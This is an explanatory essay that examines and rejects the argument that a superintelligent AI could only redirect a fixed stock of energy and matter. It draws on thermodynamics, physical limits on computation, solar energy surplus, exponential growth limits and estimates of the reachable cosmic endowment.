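# Could a Superintelligent AI Do More Than Reallocate Fixed Resources?

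## What is the argument that AI can only reallocate resources?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Stiefel and Coggan's *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* sets a higher standard, requiring the system to outdo a large population of brains, not just one, because societies advance by collective effort. Under either definition, a superintelligence is still bound by physical law because it runs on hardware, uses energy and gives off heat.

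A sceptical argument about the powers of superintelligence starts from that dependence. If the universe holds a fixed stock of energy and matter, no amount of cleverness adds to the stock. A very intelligent machine could steer more of it toward its own goals, but then less would remain for everybody else's. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The universe holds a finite amount of usable energy and matter.
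2. Physical processes already use that energy and matter for computation, at close to the highest rate that physics allows.
3. Intelligence creates neither energy nor matter.
4. So a superintelligence can only redirect energy and matter that already exist.
5. So whatever a superintelligence gains, others lose.

Strictly speaking, 4 and 5 are conclusions, but all five are called premises here because 5 in particular needs testing on its own. The list is a reconstruction. Various people have put forward parts of it, but nobody seems to have defended all of it.

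*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, contains a large part of the argument, namely that resources are finite and that AI redirects them. It describes superintelligence as something that "converts matter and energy into optimality", whatever its aims, and treats AI as a rival species competing with humanity for the "unavoidably finite resource of matter". However, the post does not discuss the idea that the universe already computes near its limit. Nor does it treat every gain for AI as a loss for people, since a superintelligence with even slight goodwill could keep humanity comfortable while giving up very little.

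### An exchange about energy and zero-sum games

The closest thing to an explicit statement of the full conclusion is in a LessWrong conversation between a user called Noosphere89 and James Stephen Brown, who writes about game theory and non-zero-sum games. Brown had asked why anyone would expect the laws of physics to bring back zero-sum games when the Sun supplies the planet with surplus energy, and whether this was a Malthusian prediction that demand would outrun limited resources.

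Noosphere89 partly agreed that AI can only reallocate resources, reasoning that all utility depends on energy and that the total amount of energy never changes. On this reasoning, everything must be zero-sum on a global scale, because otherwise someone could exploit the surplus to break the first law of thermodynamics, under which energy can't be created or destroyed. The last few centuries, in which nearly everyone could gain at once, are on this view an exception that has to end, though Noosphere89 expected better cooperation to leave more room for mutual gain than the pre-industrial world had. The prediction also assumes that nobody finds a way around the laws of thermodynamics and the speed of light. Noosphere89 gave that assumption only even odds after hearing the physicist Adam Brown argue that a far-future civilization might find one.

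James Stephen Brown replied that if this were right, there would be no life on Earth. The Earth receives a steady supply of energy from the Sun and sheds heat, and this flow will keep driving useful work for billions of years without breaking any physical law. Noosphere89 then conceded that the argument relied on the unstated assumption of a closed system, and that "globally" had meant the entire accessible universe. On that reading, the argument matters much less except over extremely long times, although it would still matter to agents with very long horizons, which may come to dominate the future.

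This is a large concession, because a claim about everything within reach over the lifetime of the stars puts almost no limit on what an AI could add to the world in the next century or the next million years. But the two of them were arguing about where to draw the boundary of the system. They did not examine whether a constant total of energy makes a contest zero-sum, even inside a closed boundary. Answering that requires knowing what people, machines and organisms use up when they use energy.

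### What sunlight brings and what it leaves behind

*How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (Kleidon, 2022) explains that the Earth sends about as much energy back to space as it receives from the Sun. Forests and factories therefore don't consume energy in the literal sense. If they did, the outgoing flow would be smaller than the incoming one by the amount they consumed.

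The Earth radiates as much energy as it receives from the Sun, but in a different form. Sunlight leaves the Sun's surface at about 5,500 °C, mostly as visible light, while the Earth radiates infrared at about −18 °C. An infrared photon (a photon is the smallest packet of light) carries much less energy than a visible one, so the Earth has to send out about 22 photons for each one that arrives, according to *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020). *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) uses the round figure of 20.

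Entropy measures this spreading out by the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what is known about a system. Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. The same energy, shared among 22 times as many photons, fits vastly more arrangements. An older formula gives the change in entropy without counting arrangements. Heat Q that enters or leaves a system at temperature T, in kelvins above absolute zero, carries entropy Q/T. One joule at the Sun's 5,800 K carries about 0.00017 joules per kelvin, while the same joule leaving at the Earth's 255 K carries about 0.0039, some 23 times as much. (A full treatment of radiation multiplies both figures by the same factor, so the ratio is unchanged.) Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system does not fall, so nothing on Earth can turn the infrared back into sunlight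 without increasing entropy elsewhere.

Free energy, which engineers often call exergy, is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. An engine running between a hot source and a cold sink can turn at most the fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of the heat into work, which is called the Carnot limit. Between sunlight at 5,800 K and the 255 K at which the planet radiates, the limit is about 96 percent. When sunlight falls on bare ground, the ground warms to about 288 K, only 33 degrees above the planet's radiating temperature, and the limit drops to about 11 percent. The energy is all still there, but most of its capacity to do work is gone. The atmosphere runs on these small temperature differences and, according to Kleidon, turns less than 1 percent of incoming sunlight into wind. Friction then turns the wind into heat. Plants and solar panels do better because they capture the light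 before it becomes heat.

Free energy also depends on the temperature of the surroundings. The figures above assume that waste heat is released at the Earth's radiating temperature; the maximum would be higher for a machine that could release it at the 2.7 K of deep space. *Photosynthetic exergy I. Thermodynamic limits for habitable-zone planets* (2026) applies the same correction to light-driven chemistry. Because the environment has a temperature of its own, only a fraction of the light's energy can become work even in principle, so the photons that drive a reaction must carry more energy than the reaction stores.

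Negentropy is the difference between the highest entropy a system could have and the entropy it has now. Arriving sunlight has high negentropy because its energy is carried by few photons and could be spread over many more. Before the Earth radiates that energy back to space, it raises the energy's entropy as far as the Earth's own temperature allows. Free energy and negentropy are two measures of the same thing. With surroundings at a fixed temperature T, the available work equals T times the entropy that the system and its surroundings can still gain.

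### Why conservation is the wrong premise

*What is energy?* (2020), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, opens by asking why people should save energy if physics says that the total stays the same. The answer is that people save free energy, the part that can do useful work. Under the first law of thermodynamics, a closed universe would still have all its energy after the stars had burned out and everything had reached one temperature, but nobody could use it. A constant total is compatible with both plenty and complete destitution, so by itself it implies nothing about scarcity or rivalry.

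Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, identified a similar mistake in a different debate. They were responding to a proposal that alien civilizations might be lying dormant until the universe cools, so as to get more computation out of their stored energy. They argued that the proposal conflated energy with free energy. In their example, an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure of unwanted bits in a computer's memory until the two temperatures are equal. The total energy of the two bodies is the same at the end as at the start, but their negentropy has been used up, at a fixed rate of one bit for each bit erased.

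The argument needs a different foundation, and the limited supply of usable energy is a respectable one. Boltzmann wrote in 1886, as quoted in Today in Science History, that the struggle for existence is mainly a struggle for available energy. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen later based a theory of economic limits on the second law of thermodynamics. In *Beyond Growth*, Daly (1996) retells his comparison with an hourglass. No sand enters or leaves the glass, just as the total amount of energy stays constant under the first law. The sand in the upper chamber can do work as it falls, but the sand in the lower chamber can do no more and nobody can turn the glass over, which illustrates the second law. Daly also distinguishes stocks from flows. The Sun is an enormous stock, but its light reaches Earth at a rate nobody sets, and people cannot use tomorrow's sunlight today. Coal and oil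 are a small stock that people can burn as fast as they like.

Georgescu-Roegen drew a conclusion very close to premise 5. He wrote that every Cadillac destroys low entropy that could have gone into a plough or a spade, and so reduces the number of human lives in the future. *The Hotelling Rule for Entropy-constrained Economic Growth* (Lozada 2017) corrects this argument. Its fixed quantity is the change in entropy that remains between the solar system's present state and its "heat death", when its temperature has evened out and nothing further can happen. A planner could ration that quantity like the oil in an oil field. If economic activity speeds up the rise of entropy, it brings the end nearer and leaves less for whoever comes later. Lozada found the model sound as physics, but also found that the limit is probably not binding, meaning that it would probably not change what a sensible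 planner did. A finite stock therefore may not lead to a contest over it.

People also misapply the second law in the opposite direction. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another LessWrong post, defines intelligence as roughly the ability to rearrange matter and energy at will, and suggests that a slightly superhuman AI might do this to most of the visible universe. One commenter objected that the AI would have to reverse entropy and probably generate unlimited energy. That objection fails, whether or not the forecast is right. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents by using free energy and warming the kitchen. Rearranging matter requires free energy, which is finite, but no physical law forbids it.

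### From a finite stock to a zero-sum contest

In game theory, a contest is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the others' loss, measured in what each side values. Poker is zero-sum if the players care only about the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, gains for some players in a non-zero-sum game do not always come with matching losses for others.

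The step from premise 1 to premise 5 treats three different claims as one: that the total is fixed, that all of it is already used, and that the contest is zero-sum. Suppose there are 100 units of free energy, of which people use 10, an AI uses 10, and 80 go to waste. If the AI takes 30 of the wasted units, the total is still 100 and people still have 10, but the AI now has 40. It is true that the AI "only redirected" what already existed, as in premise 4, but farmers also do this when they plant a field.

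Whether someone loses later depends on whether the 30 units came from what Daly calls a stock or a flow. Sunlight that falls on bare rock turns into heat within moments, so catching it with a panel takes nothing from future users. Fuel left in the ground, or hydrogen left in a cold cloud of gas, would still have been there for them to use. Producing Georgescu-Roegen's Cadillac therefore deprives future people only if it draws on a stock that would have lasted.

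Premise 2 is meant to close this gap. If physical processes already put the whole stock to use, nothing lies idle, and the AI has to take its 30 units from somebody or something. But full use doesn't establish premise 5 either. Suppose people hold 50 units and the AI holds the other 50. Each unit the AI gains is a unit people lose, so the contest is zero-sum in units. But suppose the AI offers a better design for engines and computers, which lets people do with 40 units what used to take 60, and asks for 10 units in return. People end up with fewer units but a better life, and the AI gains as well. Paul Romer, the economist whose work *Can growth continue?* summarizes, called ideas "nonrival" because everyone can use the same idea at once, such as an equation, whereas a loaf of bread has to be divided. Even without new ideas, two parties who want different things can often both gain by trading.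 The total can also shrink. If each side burns 20 units fighting over the rest, both end up poorer.

Let party i hold xᵢ units of a stock F, and let uᵢ(xᵢ) be the value party i gets from them. Premise 1 requires only that the holdings add up to no more than F. A zero-sum contest requires the values uᵢ to add up to the same number in every possible outcome. This follows if the holdings always add up to exactly F and each party's value rises linearly with its holding, at the same rate for everyone. Noosphere89 meant the remark that energy is the foundation of all utility to supply the second condition, but it can't, because everything valuable could take some energy without value being proportional to energy. For example, a space heater and a computer searching for a new drug may draw the same power but produce different amounts of value.

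The conditions would hold for some imaginable agents. If two machines each wanted as much free energy as possible for its own sake, never had enough, and had already divided up everything within reach without wasting any, they would be in a zero-sum contest.

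## Is the universe already computing near its limit?

According to premise 2, all matter already computes at close to the highest rate physics allows. Physicists do have a theorem about the maximum rate of computation, and one of them has calculated that maximum for the visible universe. Whether the universe comes close to it depends on what counts as computing.

### A speed limit set by energy

In quantum mechanics, two states of a system are distinct, or orthogonal, if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty, as with a bit that reads 0 and one that reads 1. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have, needs at least the time πħ/2E to move from one state to another distinct from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If every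 operation takes a computer into a distinct state, the computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Only a system that alternates between two states can reach that rate, and one that runs through a long series of different states can reach at most half of it.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a blend of energy levels, and each level behaves like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. The state has become distinct from its starting point when the hands, each weighted by its share of the blend, cancel out. If the level with energy Eₙ has the share pₙ, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is S = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ). For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every level makes the real part of S at least 1 − 2Et/πħ, plus 2/π times the imaginary part, where E is the average energy. When the hands cancel,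 both parts are zero, so t has to be at least πħ/2E, which is longer when the average energy is lower.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing twice that energy by πħ gives a limit of about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Adding processors doesn't raise the total, because a machine that divides its energy among N logic gates runs each one N times more slowly.

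Unlike a limit based on free energy, this limit depends on the total energy present, and a computer need not use any of it up. A kilogram of ash therefore has the same limit as a kilogram of coal, although only the coal can fuel an engine.

The rate 2E/πħ may not be a limit on calculation. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum computer whose state at any moment covers many steps of a calculation, like a long wave moving down a line. The computer passes through only about three distinct states from start to finish, however many steps the calculation has. Given enough steps, it can exceed 2E/πħ by any factor. Jordan concluded that a true limit requires further assumptions, for instance about how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals travel. If anything, this makes premise 2 harder to defend, because the universe would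 be further from a higher limit.

### From one kilogram to the visible universe

Two years later, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same formula to all the matter in the observable universe. His calculation is deliberately rough and ignores factors such as 2 and π. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, or 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, and a region as wide as the distance light travels in that time has a volume of roughly 10⁷⁸ cubic metres. At a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, the region contains about 10⁵¹ kilograms of matter, which has an energy of around 10⁶⁸ joules. Dividing that energy by ħ gives about 10¹⁰² operations per second, and multiplying by the age of the universe gives about 10¹²⁰ operations in total.

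In a talk published by Edge as *The Computational Universe*, Lloyd said the figure might be closer to 10¹²², a difference small enough to count as agreement in astrophysics. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) gives a range of 10¹²⁰ to 10¹²³.

The universe is close to its critical density, at which it has just enough energy to expand forever. At that density, the total simplifies to (t/t_P)². Here t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects matter equally. The total grows with the square of the age because an older universe has had longer to compute and has more observable matter.

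Lloyd then estimated that the same matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. This limit depends on the matter's maximum entropy, which it would reach if all of it turned into radiation. If gravity can also store information, the limit rises to 10¹²⁰ bits, but nobody can be sure of that without a quantum theory of gravity.

### When a rock counts as a computer

Lloyd offered three interpretations of these totals. The first is that they are the most a computer made of all the matter in view could have done since the Big Bang. The second is that they are the least a quantum computer would have to do to simulate the universe in full detail. Both would hold even if nothing in the universe had ever computed anything. The third, which Lloyd admitted was more controversial, is that the universe has actually performed the 10¹²⁰ operations. Premise 2 depends on this interpretation.

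That reading requires a very broad definition of an operation. Lloyd counted one each time some piece of the universe evolves by a quarter turn (π/2) in the abstract space of its quantum states. A bit makes this turn when it flips, but anything with energy E makes it 2E/πħ times a second just by existing. A kilogram of granite therefore performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, as does a kilogram of anything else, including a supercomputer. Premise 2 is true in this sense, but no observation could have made it false, because the limit and the definition of an operation are the same formula and so nothing could run below the limit.

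The claim fails if an operation must leave the matter in a distinct state. Margolus and Levitin gave the example of an isolated atom at rest in an exact energy level. It may have plenty of energy, but it never reaches a distinct state, and no measurement could detect its "turning". Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, proved that a system can reach the limit only if its state involves just two energy levels, the lowest one it occupies and one other. This excludes any system that has some chance of being found in each of its possible states, as warm matter does.

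Sönnerborn's result rules out only an exact match with the limit, so it doesn't show how far short warm matter falls. Lloyd's 2000 paper estimates that, as long as atoms remain atoms, the electrical forces between them can flip a bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, which allows a kilogram of ordinary matter about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is about fifty billion times below the limit, and it assumes the best possible arrangement of the atoms, which a rock does not have.

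### What a processor does

In the narrow sense, an operation is a step in a useful calculation, such as adding two digits. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, put a typical processor at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ logical operations per second. Lloyd's 2002 paper used a higher figure of 10¹⁴ per computer, assuming a clock that ticks a billion times a second and 10⁵ elementary logical steps per tick. Even at that rate, a one-kilogram laptop runs at about one part in 5 × 10³⁶ of its limit, and a laptop a billion times faster would still fall short by a factor of more than 10²⁷. Brains are not much closer, since they weigh about 1.4 kilograms and the estimates in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

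Lloyd gave two reasons for the shortfall. Nearly all of a laptop's energy is in the mass of its particles and performs no logic operations, and the laptop uses billions of electrons to hold a bit that one particle could hold. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) points out that quantum computers do reach the limit. This is true only if E is the energy of the interaction that flips the bit and excludes the energy in the machine's mass.

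Engineers are unlikely to build a laptop that runs at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compared the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. The figure of 10⁴⁰ for ordinary matter is a fairer benchmark, though Lloyd estimated that reading and rewriting such a machine's memory through a single fast connection would take about 10,000 years. Today's laptops are 26 powers of ten below that benchmark, so closing even a small part of the gap would improve them enormously.

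Past computing also fell far short of the limit. Lloyd estimated in 2002, erring on the high side, that all the computers ever built had performed about 10³¹ operations, while the matter in the observable universe could have performed 10¹²⁰. Two decades of growth in computing have not noticeably narrowed this 10⁸⁹-fold gap.

### What this does to premise 2

If every physical change counts as computation, a superintelligence can only redirect computation that is already happening. As with energy, the same is true of a farmer or a poet. A tonne of weeds and a tonne of wheat have the same energy and so perform the same number of operations, and writing a poem adds none to the ink and paper. People still find farming and writing worthwhile because they care which operations take place. Redirecting computation also need not make anyone worse off. If an AI turned a heap of desert sand into processors,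 the sand would perform as many operations as before, but the new ones would replace operations that nobody had been using.

If only steps of a useful calculation count as computation, the AI has added new computation, and premise 2 is false by an enormous margin. The argument seems to work only if "compute" changes its meaning halfway through. Matter is "already near the limit" if what a rock does counts as computing, but people would have something to lose only if computing means the useful calculation that a processor does.

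The processors would need power that others might also want. But that would be competition for free energy, and counting the operations of rocks doesn't show how much free energy there is to spare. Lloyd's formula gives a similar kind of total for the hot early universe, even though nearly all the energy then was in radiation at a single temperature and very little of it could do any work.

### The case that the universe is a computer

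A defender of premise 2 could reply that usefulness depends on the observer and has no place in physics. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* explains the reasoning behind Lloyd's view. The state of every particle encodes information, and the laws of physics transform that information systematically, much as an operating system does. Lloyd's stronger point is that almost any interaction between particles is enough to build the logic gates of a quantum computer, so the universe can carry out any computation that a quantum computer could. An exact simulation of a rock would also take at least as many operations as Lloyd's formula assigns to the rock, so the number seems to measure something real.

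Premise 2 still fails even if all of this is true. If matter can carry out any computation, people or machines could get far more out of a rock than they do now, so the rock has the spare capacity that premise 2 was supposed to rule out. The simulation would produce only a very detailed account of a rock. Lloyd conceded in the Edge talk that one way for a system to evolve is to "sit there like a lump", and that people might not call this computation, so on Lloyd's own account the answer depends on how one defines the word.

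Researchers who hold that all physical systems compute still tend to count only certain processes when they study a particular system. Kurian, who takes this view because all physical systems process information, estimated that life on Earth has performed at most about 10⁶⁰ operations over the planet's history. That estimate is based on cellular protein fibres that can share a single ultraviolet photon. Counting only the firing of nerve cells would have given about 10⁴⁰. Lloyd and Reilly, who write that "the universe computes", counted the chemical bonds that living things make and break, and got 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵². The totals differ by a factor of up to 10²⁰, mostly because they count different things as operations.

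We can also draw the line between what computes and what doesn't without appealing to anyone's taste. Philosophers have long argued over what separates a calculator from a rock, and Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, warns that the obvious answer is harder to justify than one might expect. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considered the claim that a waterfall plays chess, since one can label its states so that they correspond to good moves. He suggested giving a chess program access to the waterfall and checking whether it needs less time or memory than a program without access. If it doesn't, whoever chose the labels was working out the moves. Aaronson conjectured, but did not prove, that a waterfall would fail this test. A processor passes it easily, and it's hard to imagine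 a rock doing so.

### Two totals near 10¹²⁰

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated that a civilization in an accelerating universe can process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in all of the future. They divided the total energy it could ever gather by the minimum energy needed to process one bit. They noticed that the result was close to Lloyd's figure for the past. This similarity might also seem to support premise 2, by suggesting that the universe has done 10¹²⁰ operations, has about as many left, and is therefore halfway through its computing.

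But the two totals count different things. Lloyd's is the number of operations that all the matter in view could have performed by having energy, while Krauss and Starkman's is the number of bits that an observer in one place could process by using up energy, with each bit requiring a minimum amount. Under Lloyd's formula, a store of energy that was never used up would allow more operations every second, forever, so the future total would have no limit. And since Lloyd's operations need not use anything up, performing them in the past would not have reduced the number possible in the future.

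Krauss and Starkman made one estimate in Lloyd's unit, which came to about a sixth of their main figure. It covers machines scattered through space that compute where they are and send their results home before the expansion of the universe cuts them off. This estimate is a closer match for Lloyd's total, but both are upper limits and they apply to different regions of space, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of any task that is complete.

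The two main figures are close because their formulas are similar. Each formula multiplies c⁵/Għ, where G is the gravitational constant, by the square of a time. Lloyd used the age of the universe. Krauss and Starkman used 1/H, where H is the rate at which the universe expands, and their formula has an extra factor of about one fiftieth. The age of the universe and 1/H happen to be nearly equal at present. Lloyd's calculation would have given about 10¹¹⁸ when the universe was a tenth of its present age, regardless of how much computing was still to come.

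## How much usable energy lies unclaimed within reach?

The world's energy supply in 2025 was about 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules), an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026). The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 9,000 times as much. That is less than one part in two billion of the Sun's total output, which is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 20 trillion times human use. One second of that output would cover more than 600,000 years of human use at the 2025 rate.

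Living things depend on the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that took much of it would do harm. A little of the light that misses the Earth warms other planets and dust, and the rest spreads out through space. Nobody uses this light, and it is a flow in Daly's sense, so catching this year's light would take nothing from anyone, now or later.

Catching all of the Sun's light would take an enormous number of collectors orbiting it, called a Dyson swarm after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea in 1960. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how an automated industry might build one out of the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They assumed that a third of the collected light becomes useful power, a tenth of that power goes into launching material, half the planet is suitable for making collectors,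 and each batch takes five years to make and put in place. The work speeds up because new collectors power more mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of it mined in the last four. Half its mass, spread over a sphere at its distance from the Sun, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

The timetable depends on factories that can mine materials and build and repair more factories without human help, which nobody has yet. If each cycle took fifty years instead of five, the job would still take only a few centuries. The solar system seems to have enough material and energy for the project. The engineering is missing, and a superintelligence might supply it.

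### How long could growth continue?

Exponential growth would use up even this surplus quickly. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times current energy use, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, this takes ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 1.9 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + g) years, or about 30.6 / ln(1 + g). That is about 1,040 years at 3 percent annual growth and about 220 years at 15 percent.

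Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, made similar calculations for five limits. They started from a demand of 633 exajoules a year and calculated a coefficient k for each limit, which measures how far the limit is above that demand on a logarithmic scale. Dividing k by the growth rate gives the number of years until demand reaches the limit. Their times to reach the Sun's output are slightly shorter than the ones above, mainly because they compound growth continuously rather than once a year.

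| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 300 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth to the boiling point of water | 330 | 67 |
| The Earth's fuels run out | 680 | 147 |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 204 |
| Further growth requires expanding faster than light | 1,340 | 237 |

Nearly all of the fuel in the third row is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn. Nachtrieb and Smith put its energy at 1.6 × 10¹³ exajoules, more than twenty million times that of all the coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last about 26 billion years at the 2025 rate of world energy use, but only 680 years if that use grew 3 percent a year.

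The last row follows from geometry. A civilization that has used up one star needs others, and the number of stars within a distance X grows with the cube of X. For energy use to keep growing at a rate r, the frontier has to move outwards at rX/3, which reaches the speed of light when X is 3c/r. That distance is 100 light-years from home if growth is 3 percent a year, and 20 light-years if it is 15 percent. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so steady exponential growth would fail long before the civilization had used the whole galaxy.

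Most of this energy would have to be used away from the Earth because of the waste heat. Pueyo (2018) pointed out in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that power beamed down from solar collectors in space would warm the planet as well. Pueyo expected superintelligence to loosen the limits on energy at first, but warned that faster growth might soon use up the gain.

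Energy use grew by about 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, which is closer to the table's 3 percent column than to its 15 percent column. Nachtrieb and Smith took the higher rate from five years of growth in data centres' electricity use, which they attribute to AI, and applied it to all the world's energy from the start. But Gurses put data centres at about 0.7 percent of the world's energy supply in 2025, including the losses in generating their electricity. If only that part grew at 15 percent, it would reach the Sun's output about 35 years later than the table shows. Nachtrieb and Smith also listed factors that could slow the growth, including energy prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

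Smith, one of the two authors, works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which stands to gain if energy collection moves into space, as the paper recommends. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the conflict of interest matters more for the choice of growth rate and the recommendation.

These dates give some support to Noosphere89's view that the age of easy mutual gain is an exception. Energy use can't grow at 3 percent a year for even two thousand years. But for several centuries at least, an AI could increase its energy use enormously without taking any from people, if it collected and used the energy in space.

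### The cosmological event horizon

The Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, and there are billions of other galaxies. The accelerating expansion of space limits how many of those galaxies a civilization could ever reach. Gravity holds together the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies. Everything beyond the group recedes as space expands, and dark energy makes the expansion accelerate.

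A spacecraft heading for a distant galaxy therefore has to cover the present distance plus whatever the expansion adds during the trip. Cosmologists simplify the problem with comoving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches along with space and matches ordinary distance today. Let a(t) be the size of the grid at time t, relative to its size now. In a short time dt, light crosses a comoving distance of c dt/a(t), so the farthest it can ever get is the sum of all these steps from now on:

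D = c ∫ dt/a(t)

According to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), distances between galaxy groups will eventually double every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, light will then travel half as far in each such period as in the one before. These steps add up to a finite distance even though the light travels forever, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on add up to one. Ord puts the total at 16.5 billion light-years.

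That distance is the cosmological event horizon. Nothing sent out today, at any speed, will ever reach a galaxy beyond it. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light now arriving from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, an image of the distant universe, are already beyond the horizon, and astronomers can see them only by light that left them long ago.

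The event horizon is farther away than the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, which is 14.4 billion light-years. A signal sent today can still reach some galaxies that recede faster than light, because the expansion carries the signal outwards too. The observable universe extends much farther, to 46.4 billion light-years, so less than 5 percent of its volume is within reach. All of this assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant.

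### Estimates of the cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the passage. Bostrom estimated that probes that build copies of themselves from material they find could reach more than 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light, or more than 10²⁰ at 99 percent of light speed, before the expansion of space put the rest out of range.

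Suppose one star in ten has a planet that people could live on, perhaps after some engineering, and each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives per planet, or 10³⁵ lives across 10¹⁹ planets.

The second half of the estimate is about minds that run on computers. A Dyson swarm around a star like the Sun could power about 10⁴⁷ useful operations per second if the computers wasted almost no energy. Over 10²⁰ stars and 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years, that comes to 10⁸⁵ operations. A brain that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second performs about 3 × 10²⁶ in a century, so the total would be enough for more than 10⁵⁸ century-long lives. Newberry notes in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom offered both 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ as minimum figures.

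The second figure depends heavily on how efficient the computers are. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment* gives a star only 10⁴² operations per second, a hundred thousand times fewer, which amounts to assuming that each operation uses far more energy. These estimates show how much could be done with energy that now benefits no one, which is useful to know even if one doesn't think the universe should contain as many people as possible.

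Getting to the stars would use energy, but Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilization with a Dyson swarm could launch probes towards every reachable galaxy with a trivial share of its energy. Fixed launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, and each would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket for slowing down on arrival. They considered nuclear fission rockets for probes launched at 50 percent of light speed, fusion rockets at 80 percent and antimatter rockets at 99 percent. Intergalactic dust would destroy many of the fastest probes, so they allowed 40 of those for each galaxy, compared with two of the slower ones.

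The fusion fleet, with about 1.5 billion probes of 15 tonnes each, takes the most energy to launch. The probes' combined kinetic energy is 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, more than humanity would use in two billion years at the 2025 rate. A Dyson swarm could supply that in six hours, even if two thirds of the sunlight and half of the launch power went to waste.

The six-hour figure depends heavily on the machine's size. With a 500-tonne machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg took as a cautious upper limit, the same launches would use about 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That is still short compared with the billions of years the journeys would take. They thought the weakest parts of the plan were the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, even getting beyond the Local Group would become difficult.

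### Why the counts of galaxies differ

Armstrong and Sandberg found about 4 billion galaxies within reach at 99 percent of light speed, while Ord found about 20 billion within reach at light speed. The difference in speed is too small to explain this nearly fivefold gap, over half of which comes from different estimates of how many galaxies a given volume contains. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, while Ord used a later survey with more than twice as many. There may be many more small, faint galaxies that nobody has detected, which would raise the count without adding much matter.

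The two estimates also differ in whether the probes keep up their speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way, so they gradually lose speed relative to the galaxies they pass, because space is expanding. Ord assumed that a spacecraft could maintain its speed, for instance by stopping at galaxies along the route and accelerating again. A craft that holds half the speed of light gets half as far as light does, while one that starts at that speed and coasts gets only about a quarter as far as light. Since the number of galaxies within reach depends on the cube of the distance, the craft that holds its speed can reach about eight times as many.

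| Speed, as a share of light speed | Armstrong and Sandberg (coasting) | Ord (speed maintained) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 0.76 billion | 10 billion |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 19 billion |

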